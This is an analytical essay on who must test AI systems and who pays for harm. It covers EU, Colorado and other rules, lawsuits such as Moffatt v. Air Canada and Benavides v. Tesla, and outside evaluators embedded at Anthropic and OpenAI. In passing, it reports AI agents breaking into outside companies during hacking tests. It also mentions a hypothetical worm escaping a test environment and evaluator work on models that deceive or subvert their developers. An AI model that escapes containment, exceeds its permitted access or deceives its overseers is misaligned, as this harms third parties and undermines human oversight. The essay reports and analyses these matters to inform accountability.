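In the EU, the software firm will have to test the hiring tool for accuracy and bias from December 2027, unless the tool is exempt because it was on sale before then. The agency will have to monitor the tool, make sure trained staff oversee it and tell applicants about it. In Colorado, the software firm will have to supply documents, and the agency will have to offer notices, explanations and reviews. The model's developer may have no duties there if it didn't design or market the model for such decisions, or didn't know that the software firm had built it into a hiring tool.

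| Test | Who is best placed to run it? | Who must run it under these laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help someone build a weapon or hack a network? | Developer | Developer in the EU; in California and New York, only as its own policy provides |
| Does the chatbot state the refund rule correctly? | Agency | Nobody |
| Does the hiring tool rank people accurately and without bias? | Software firm | Software firm in the EU from December 2027; nobody in Colorado |
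| Does the tool work for the agency's own applicants? | Agency | Nobody |
| Do the agency's staff notice bad rankings? | Agency | Nobody |

Local rules can add to these requirements. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year.

The gaps in required testing are mostly on the deployer's side, where tests depend on local facts. The gap may be sensible for the chatbot, because a legal duty to test every customer-service bot would cost many small businesses more than it saved, and the agency already has some reason to avoid angering customers. It is harder to defend for the hiring tool, because rejected applicants aren't customers and rarely learn why they were rejected.

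### How much testing is enough?

Even where the law requires a test, it rarely specifies how thorough the test must be. Suppose the hiring tool passes 60% of qualified men and 50% of qualified women. If the software firm tests it on 100 of each, it has about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 1,000 of each, the chance is above 99%. After either test, the firm could write that it had tested for bias against a threshold set in advance, but the smaller test would more often let it report no significant difference.

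European technical standards are supposed to settle such questions, and their absence is one reason for the delay. Until they are published, each provider must decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate". A fixed sample size in the law would not suit every system, since a sample large enough for a hiring tool may be too small to detect a rare medical error. Without a standard, though, an inspector can easily check whether a test report exists but will find it much harder to argue that the test was too small.

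### What deployers may not be told

The AI Act lists the minimum information that model developers must give to companies that build on their models, and test results aren't on the list. The AI Office can see the developer's evaluations, but an agency that has to choose a model might not be able to.

Colorado's law lets a developer withhold trade secrets, but the developer must tell the deployer when it withholds information the deployer needs for its own disclosures. The developer's duty to announce important updates is more useful than this notice, because the deployer then knows when to repeat its own tests. The state asked for comments on whether its rules should specify what developers must disclose about known limitations, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. It also asked how to divide duties when a deployer relies on a tool that an outside vendor runs. In that case the vendor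 may hold all the records, and the deployer would have to explain a decision it can't reconstruct.

### Can the regulators check?

Colorado's legislature set aside $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the attorney general's office would need two extra days of staff time a week. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, the office must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking it to court, if a fix is possible and the company hasn't broken the law knowingly or repeatedly. This protects companies that make honest mistakes, but gives them less reason to look for mistakes before a regulator does.

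The AI Office has much stronger powers over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The omnibus requires "adequate" resources for the office but sets no budget or staffing level.

The supply chain also determines who supervises the model and the hiring tool. If the model's developer also sold the tool, the AI Office would supervise both. Because a separate software firm sells the tool, a national authority will supervise it and the AI Office will supervise the model. If applicants suffer because the tool and the model work badly together, the two regulators will have to combine what they know.

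### The argument about cost and duplication

Businesses object that these laws cost too much and overlap. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says Colorado has published no numerical estimate of compliance costs. The attorney general has said his office will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replies that this promise isn't binding. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. If it can't have that, it wants a grace period or staged deadlines.

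The complaint about timing is fair, because a company can't design a process around rules that may appear only days before they apply. The rules also overlap. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the thresholds for coverage as vastly different. An employer in both states may have to decide separately under each state's rules whether the same hiring tool is covered.

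Legislators have already accepted much of this argument. New York copied California's thresholds. Colorado lets lenders reuse notices that federal law already requires, if those notices also meet the state's requirements. The EU will allow exemptions from some AI Act duties where product-safety law gives equal protection. It conceded in the omnibus that the burden had been "heavier than expected". Consumer groups want stronger rules, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two others in asking Colorado for them.

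Duplicate paperwork, though, is a much better argument for testing the tool once and sharing the results than for not testing it. If a bias test costs the software firm $100,000 and 400 employers use the tool, the test costs $250 per employer. Making each employer repeat it would cost $40m and mostly produce the same answer. Delay also does harm that compliance estimates leave out. If the tool wrongly rejects 300 qualified people a year and the required test would have exposed the fault, the EU's sixteen-month postponement means another 400 wrongful rejections.

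## How do courts divide liability after harm?

No law requires the travel agency to test its chatbot's refund answers before launch, but a traveller who loses £900 because of a wrong answer can sue the agency and argue that a careful company would have tested the answers. A judgment comes too late to prevent her loss, though companies may test more if they expect to lose such cases.

### What a claimant has to prove

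To win a negligence claim, a claimant has to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused her loss. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains how American courts might apply this to AI developers. Courts often treat breaking a safety law as powerful evidence of carelessness, and they give a lot of weight to industry practice. So a developer takes a legal risk if it skips a test that its rivals all run, but the claimant has much less evidence of carelessness if nobody in the industry runs it.

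The general duty of care covers physical injury and property damage. It covers purely financial losses only in limited situations, such as when someone relies on careless advice. The traveller relied on the chatbot's advice, but the friend who paid for half of the trip never saw it and would probably have no claim in negligence.

Causation can be the hardest part of a claim that a company carelessly failed to run a test. Suppose the test would have had a 60% chance of exposing the fault, and the company would then have had an 80% chance of fixing it in time. The test would have had a 48% chance of preventing the harm. Civil courts usually require claimants to show that the failure to test more likely than not caused their harm, so this claimant loses. Everyone else harmed in the same way also loses, even though the test would have prevented nearly half of such harm on average.

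Product liability concerns the product more than the company's conduct. The claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, design, or warnings. Florida's courts use two tests for a defect, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). A product is defective under the first if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

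It is unclear whether software counts as a product in the United States. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that the most common answer was no, unless the software was part of a physical product. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to go ahead.

A company that has been sued can use several defences, which often overlap.

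| Defence | What the company argues | Example from the travel agency |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | It didn't owe the claimant any care | The model's developer never dealt with the traveller |
| Misuse | Someone used the product in an unforeseeable way | The traveller relied on the refund chatbot for tax advice |
| User fault | The claimant was careless too | She ignored a specific warning about the answer |
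| Waiver | The claimant gave up the right to sue | She accepted terms that bar negligence claims |
| Broken causation | Something else caused the loss | A clerk corrected the chatbot before she cancelled |

### An airline answers for its chatbot

The closest real case to the traveller's is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt paid C$1,630 for two flights, and Air Canada refused to give him a partial refund.

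The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission" and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them. The tribunal ordered it to pay C$812, including C$651 in damages.

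The Air Canada decision supports holding deployers responsible for what their chatbots tell customers, but it doesn't settle how much they should test. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that brought its contract and records of 500 checked answers might do better. The tribunal also didn't consider whether a software supplier should share the loss. Business Law Today points out that the decision did not come from a court. The award was also small, and an agency would have to pay roughly ten like it to match the cost of the £5,000 round of testing.

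### Google and the argument that users can check

A Munich court went further in LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May. Two related publishing companies had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When someone searched for the publisher's shop and the German word for a scam, the summary began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. Google's model had apparently confused the publishers with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited didn't mention the publishers.

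German courts had usually held search engines liable for other people's content only after a complaint about an obvious violation. The Munich court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they were newly worded and included claims that were not in any of the sources. If Google had not been liable, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, since the owners of the source websites had never made the false claims.

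Google argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can follow the links. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not usually excuse whoever made it. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Google's argument is also weak because the users who could check the links were not the ones losing their reputation.

The judgment is an interim injunction, which exposes Google to fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition but awards no damages. The court did not have to decide whether Google had been careless, because this kind of order doesn't require fault. It did find that Google could have compared its summaries with their sources and had failed to do so even after the publishers complained. PPC Land notes that two of the publishers' objections failed, one because the publishers hadn't proved the statement false.

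Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management, and The Decoder (2026) reports that it still argues people can verify the answers. A Berlin court disagreed with Munich four days after the Munich decision, though in a different kind of case. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims, reasoning that users understand the summaries as drawn from other websites. The law firm prefers Berlin's approach and warns that broad liability could lead companies to block too much.

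In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) defends the Munich result by comparing AI systems with employees. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their errors, so excusing it for an AI's errors would reward it for replacing them. Schneier also estimates that Google produces 16,000 false summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10%. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of it would be a lot of errors.

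Google both developed and deployed the model, so the judgment doesn't show how a court would divide liability between two companies. The Munich judges stressed that only Google could influence the algorithms. A travel agency that rents a model has much less control over it, though the agency still chooses to publish the answers.

### An employer's software supplier

*Mobley v. Workday* raises the question of how to divide liability between the company that supplies software and the company that uses it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disabilities.

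Workday argued that it only provided software and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the central claims proceed. She reasoned that employers may have delegated to Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates, which could make Workday their agent under discrimination law. She dismissed the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

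In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join an age-discrimination claim against the company. The two rulings let Mobley try to prove that the software discriminates, but did not decide whether it does.

If the agency theory succeeds, it could give suppliers a strong reason to test. A supplier could compare results across all of its customers, while a single employer sees only its own applicants. The employer that chose the tool could still be liable. But the theory depends on the supplier doing part of the employer's job, so it may be harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model that a hiring firm builds on, which would be further from the decision.

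### A death and the terms of use

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, claiming negligence and defective design and warnings. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to release it before a rival's product.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It blamed misuse of ChatGPT and pointed out that under its terms, minors needed a parent's consent to use the service, self-harm was a prohibited use, and users were not to rely on its output alone. It also argued that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. No court had made findings on these arguments at that stage.

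The terms are a weaker defence than they may look. California generally allows minors to cancel contracts, and a ban on using a product for self-harm suggests that the company foresaw the danger. Misuse is usually a good defence only when it was unforeseeable. However, the chatbot's repeated referrals to help could be evidence of reasonable care, depending on what else it told him. The allegation about testing will matter legally only if the parents can link the missing tests to the death. They would have to show what another few months of testing would probably have revealed, and that OpenAI would have acted on it.

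States have since sued OpenAI too, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight attorneys general on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, especially for children. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A state usually isn't bound by an arbitration clause or a waiver that its residents accepted. It can also sue a company for misleading the public without proving what caused each person's harm. If these suits succeed, companies could face more legal risk when they make safety claims they haven't tested, although the money might go to the states instead of the victims.

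### How a jury divided the fault for a Tesla crash

The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned numerical shares of responsibility to the developer and the user. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

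According to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group that supports Tesla's appeal, the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability. They argued that the car lacked a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, 67%. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59m and Angulo's at $70m, or $129m in total. Tesla's 33% share is $42.57m, which matches the $19.5m and $23.1m reported by CBT News for the two awards. The jury added $200m in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and are not reduced by the driver's share, bringing the total against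 Tesla to about $243m.

The driver's 67% share was $86.43m. He had already settled with the plaintiffs, and few drivers could pay anything close to that. Under a rule that makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss, Tesla would have owed the full $129m and could have tried to recover part of it from him. The rule therefore determines who bears the loss when a careless user cannot pay.

The result would also have been different if the driver had been the plaintiff. Most fatal Autopilot crashes killed the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would receive nothing. If his losses were $10m, he would receive $3.3m in a state that reduced damages in proportion to fault. Barring his claim completely gives users a strong reason to be careful, but it weakens the manufacturer's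 reason to guard against carelessness it can easily predict.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation wants no punitive damages, or at most an amount equal to the compensation.

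| If the appeals court | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| upholds the award | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| limits punitive damages to three times compensation | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| limits them to the same amount as compensation | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| removes punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| overturns the verdict | $0 | $0 | $0 |

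The Chamber of Commerce argues that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that McGee overrode the system by pressing the accelerator, and that extra braking in response to false alarms could have caused other crashes. The Chamber is right that a jury shouldn't judge a 2019 car by later technology, which is also the rule in Florida law. But a manufacturer can test whether a camera or a limit on where Autopilot works would have prevented more harm than it caused. The Chamber also predicts that the verdict will discourage safety innovation, but it doesn't measure this.

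The case also bears on whether companies are better off not knowing about a danger. Punitive damages required proof of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and the jury was instructed to consider what Tesla knew, so a report of a danger that Tesla then ignored would have hurt its defense. But Washington Legal Foundation cites Tesla's studies of driver attention, and its later changes, as reasons not to punish the company. The foundation also cites an earlier Florida decision in which Chrysler's testing and corrections helped defeat punitive damages. A company that tests its products and fixes the problems it finds may therefore reduce its legal risk.

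### Who pays when an agent causes harm during a test?

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law for much of AI regulation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that liability law would be more effective than new rules. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach involving its models, the administration's new task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and threatened unspecified consequences.

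This approach is hard to apply to the 2026 incidents. The companies that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into during tests had not bought anything or accepted any terms, and in the Hugging Face case there was no separate deployer or user to share the blame.

In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm that then escapes from the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable for negligence. That argument seems fairly strong for the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills with its usual safeguards off and believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. Hugging Face would still have to prove a loss that the law compensates, which is easier for damaged equipment than for staff time spent on an investigation.

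A claimant could also try strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Courts rarely add activities to this category, and they usually don't apply it to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it. The limit on sold objects doesn't matter during a test, because the developer still controls the agent. But if ordinary precautions would have contained the agent, a court may blame carelessness rather than treat the test as an activity that is dangerous even when done carefully.

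Hacking laws may not make a developer liable when its agent leaves a test, because the main American statute generally applies to someone who intentionally gains access without permission, and the developer may not have intended the agent to leave. Legal experts told Eastland that current law on cybersecurity and defective products may be too weak for federal authorities to act when agents cause harm. Few precedents address how careful a developer must be or how much responsibility falls on the user who instructed the agent.

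Liability for accidents during testing would affect how developers test. If a test has a 2% chance of causing a $20m break-in, a developer that has to pay for the damage expects to lose $400,000, so it would be worth spending up to that much on isolating the test computers. A developer that never pays has no financial reason to isolate them. But liability might also lead a developer that already tests too little to run fewer tests instead of safer ones.

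### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new product-liability directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still applies to older ones. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity.

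Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, how it interacts with other products, and any ability to keep learning after release.

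Suppose a software firm sells hospitals a chatbot built on another company's model, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose that injures a patient. The firm is the manufacturer, but the model's developer can also be liable if its model was a defective component. If both are liable, the patient can claim the whole loss from either. A hospital that only uses the chatbot isn't a manufacturer, though national law may still make it liable for negligence.

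The manufacturer owes the patient the same amount even if the nurse also made a mistake. In the Tesla case, a similar rule would have let the victims recover the whole $129m from the manufacturer. But if the injured person was herself at fault, a court can reduce or deny her compensation.

The directive also makes it easier for the patient to prove her case. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test reports, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

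In technically complex cases, a court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows this was likely but faces excessive difficulty proving it even after disclosure. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

A company can't disclose a test it never ran, so the duty to disclose does not by itself penalise skipping one. The presumption about safety rules might penalise this, because failing to run a required test could count as breaking such a rule. But the AI Act's testing duties for AI in medical devices have been delayed until August 2028, so until then a patient would have to rely on other safety rules or prove the defect in another way.

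There is also a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defence depends on what was knowable in general, not on what the company had found out, so a developer can't use it just because it chose not to look for defects.

Under the directive, companies can't use contract terms to exclude or cap what they owe an injured person. A clause that made the patient accept all the risk would have no effect on her claim. Companies can still negotiate how to divide the cost among themselves. For example, an integrator can agree not to recover its losses from the maker of a defective software component if that maker is a small firm.

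The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. It therefore wouldn't help the traveller who lost £900 or a rejected job applicant. It also wouldn't compensate a company hacked during a test, because only individuals can claim and the developer may not yet have put the agent on the market.

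### The directive that the EU withdrew

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these cases. It covered claims based on fault under national law and would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. A job applicant who suspected a hiring tool of bias might have used both rules. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

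The 2026 incidents have revived the argument. Jahangir reports that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, see legal gaps that leave people and businesses without full protection when large developers' experiments cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The Act may be enough to prevent harm if the AI Office enforces it well, but its fines don't compensate victims, and the Munich court noted that people harmed by AI still need remedies under other laws.

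Even under the withdrawn proposal, claimants would have had to prove that someone broke a duty, and what a developer must do before testing an agent is still unsettled. National negligence law already allows some of these claims, so the main problems are proving them and the differences between countries.

### Are court awards likely to change testing?

Lawsuits have some advantages over rules written in advance. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that courts can judge each case on its facts, even when technology changes faster than regulation, and that courts may be harder for an industry to influence than a single agency. A company can also be liable even if it has met every regulation, which gives it a reason to test more than the minimum. Still, they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one, because many harms never lead to a successful claim.

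Delay weakens the threat of liability. The Tesla verdict came more than six years after the crash. By then the company had sold newer versions of its system, and the appeal could still overturn the award. If another AI case takes six years to reach judgment, the developer may have replaced the model many times by then.

Most cases also end without a judgment. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla turned down an offer to settle the Benavides case for $60m, and that many similar cases had ended in dismissal or settlement before trial. Leaving aside legal fees, risking a $243m verdict instead made financial sense only if Tesla thought its chance of losing was below about 25%. In September 2026, Tesla settled another case over a fatal Autopilot crash before it reached a jury, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential.

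A settlement can still deter a company because it costs money. But if the settlement is confidential, other companies learn little about which missing test led to the payment. And without a ruling, courts have no new precedent on how much testing is enough.

Some victims can't bring a case because people with small losses often need to sue together, and courts don't always let them. In October 2026, a federal appeals court undid a class action over Tesla's claims about self-driving, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

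The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose victims sue over 30% of the harm a developer causes, win half of those claims and receive the money six years later. If the developer discounts future costs by 10% a year, it treats each dollar of harm as a cost of about 8.5 cents. In the earlier example of a $500m accident, it would stop after 2.6 units of testing instead of 15, leaving $59m of expected harm instead of $5m.

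Higher damages could make up for some of this. If only 15% of the harm leads to payment, awards would have to be nearly seven times the harm for the developer to face the full cost, even without the delay. Tesla's total of $243m is 5.7 times its share of the compensation, so an award that looks excessive for one crash might be reasonable across many. But the jury had to consider Tesla's knowledge, misconduct and finances, not how often harm leads to payment. Very large awards also can't deter a developer that is unable to pay them.

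There is little evidence yet of how liability affects companies' testing. Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the error so that it could update its chatbot, and Google's summaries about the publishers changed after the publishers complained. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued. These product changes were all made or promised before any ruling against the company. Complaints and publicity may have prompted them as much as the law did, and none of them shows whether the company now tests more before release.

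## Can audits, certificates and insurance make up for missing tests?

Lawsuits come years after the harm, and the law requires few tests of ordinary AI products before launch. A travel agency that wants more reassurance can ask an outsider to check the developer's work, or buy insurance and leave the questions to the insurer. Either can lead to tests that nobody would otherwise have run, but it can also persuade people that a product is safe when nobody has tested the part that matters to them.

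### Who does the checking?

A developer reviewing its own model can use all its records and staff, but it decides what to look for and what to publish. Most tests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards are of this kind. A customer checks its own use of the product, as the travel agency did with its 500 refund questions, and usually keeps the results private. In an independent audit, an outsider compares a product or a company's conduct with a stated standard and reports to people who want to rely on the result.

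Outside testing isn't always an audit. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent teams that used their own methods to test GPT-5 for hacking, deception and other dangers. Such tests can reveal new faults without showing whether the company met any standard. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had to correct the impression that it was an auditor, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

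There may not yet be much to audit for the most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. It is much easier to audit a claim that a customer service chatbot states a company's refund rule correctly at least 99.5% of the time, which an auditor could already check.

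### How to read an assurance statement

Suppose the travel agency's supplier says its chatbot has been "independently tested for safety". Before relying on this, the agency needs to know which version the tester examined, which risks it tested for, what access it had, what standard it applied, when it did the work, what it found, and who may rely on the findings.

Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR published a review of that argument in May 2026 (METR, 2026), and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives more detail on the evidence.

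| What to look for | METR's review |
|---|---|
| Version | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models |
| Scope | One section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report |
| Access | Non-public material, including answers to more than two dozen questions that METR had asked for an earlier review |
| Standard | METR's own judgement of whether the evidence supported the conclusion |
| Date | 8 May 2026 |
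| Findings | The conclusion was right, but the report's evidence for it was inadequate |
| Who may rely on it | Anyone can read it, but readers have no contract with METR |

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but its most useful findings were about the evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results.

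The review helps readers judge how carefully Anthropic argued, but a travel agency can't use it to find out how well a model answers questions about refunds. It also doesn't cover the more capable models Anthropic has released since.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this: outsiders used to test a model's final version shortly before release, but the fault behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, also points out that some risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

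Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work on these terms. OpenAI followed a month later with agreements with four organisations, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table sets out the terms of three of the five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access | What the company can redact | Publication |
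|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; Apollo can use what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
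| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce controls the report but can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |

The terms for METR come from Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes Anthropic's announcement. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives the terms for Transluce's pilot, which starts in December and lasts six weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.

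METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less to rely on than a report written for them.

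Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't meet the September promise of employee-level access. Transluce likewise says its own pilot is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

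Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims, as auditors do in other industries. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this plan. One such claim is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. This approach partly answers Cotra's objection, since the company and the evaluator can agree on the claims even if no general standard exists. But when evaluators find no evidence against such a claim, it is still hard to know whether they have searched enough to support it.

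### What a redacted report is worth

The first large report from inside Anthropic was about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, not about harm to customers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR used about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

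Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from this report, so it doesn't show how well the narrower redaction categories announced in October will work. Redactions mattered less in METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in 2026. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

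A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report because the missing information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". This is a serious concern because publishing the information could intensify the race. But the committee could have read the report in private, and a company that can refuse such a request is not yet fully accountable for its answer.

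Even so, the access gave outsiders information they would not otherwise have had. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low. But it considers it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold, a doubt that a developer reviewing its own work might not have published.

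### When the tested company chooses or pays the tester

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, it has a 50% chance of losing a client whose future business is worth £500,000, so reporting costs it £250,000 on average. If it hides the fault, it has a 2% chance of being caught in a scandal that costs it £5m, so hiding costs it £100,000 on average. The auditor therefore makes more money, on average, by hiding the fault.

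METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

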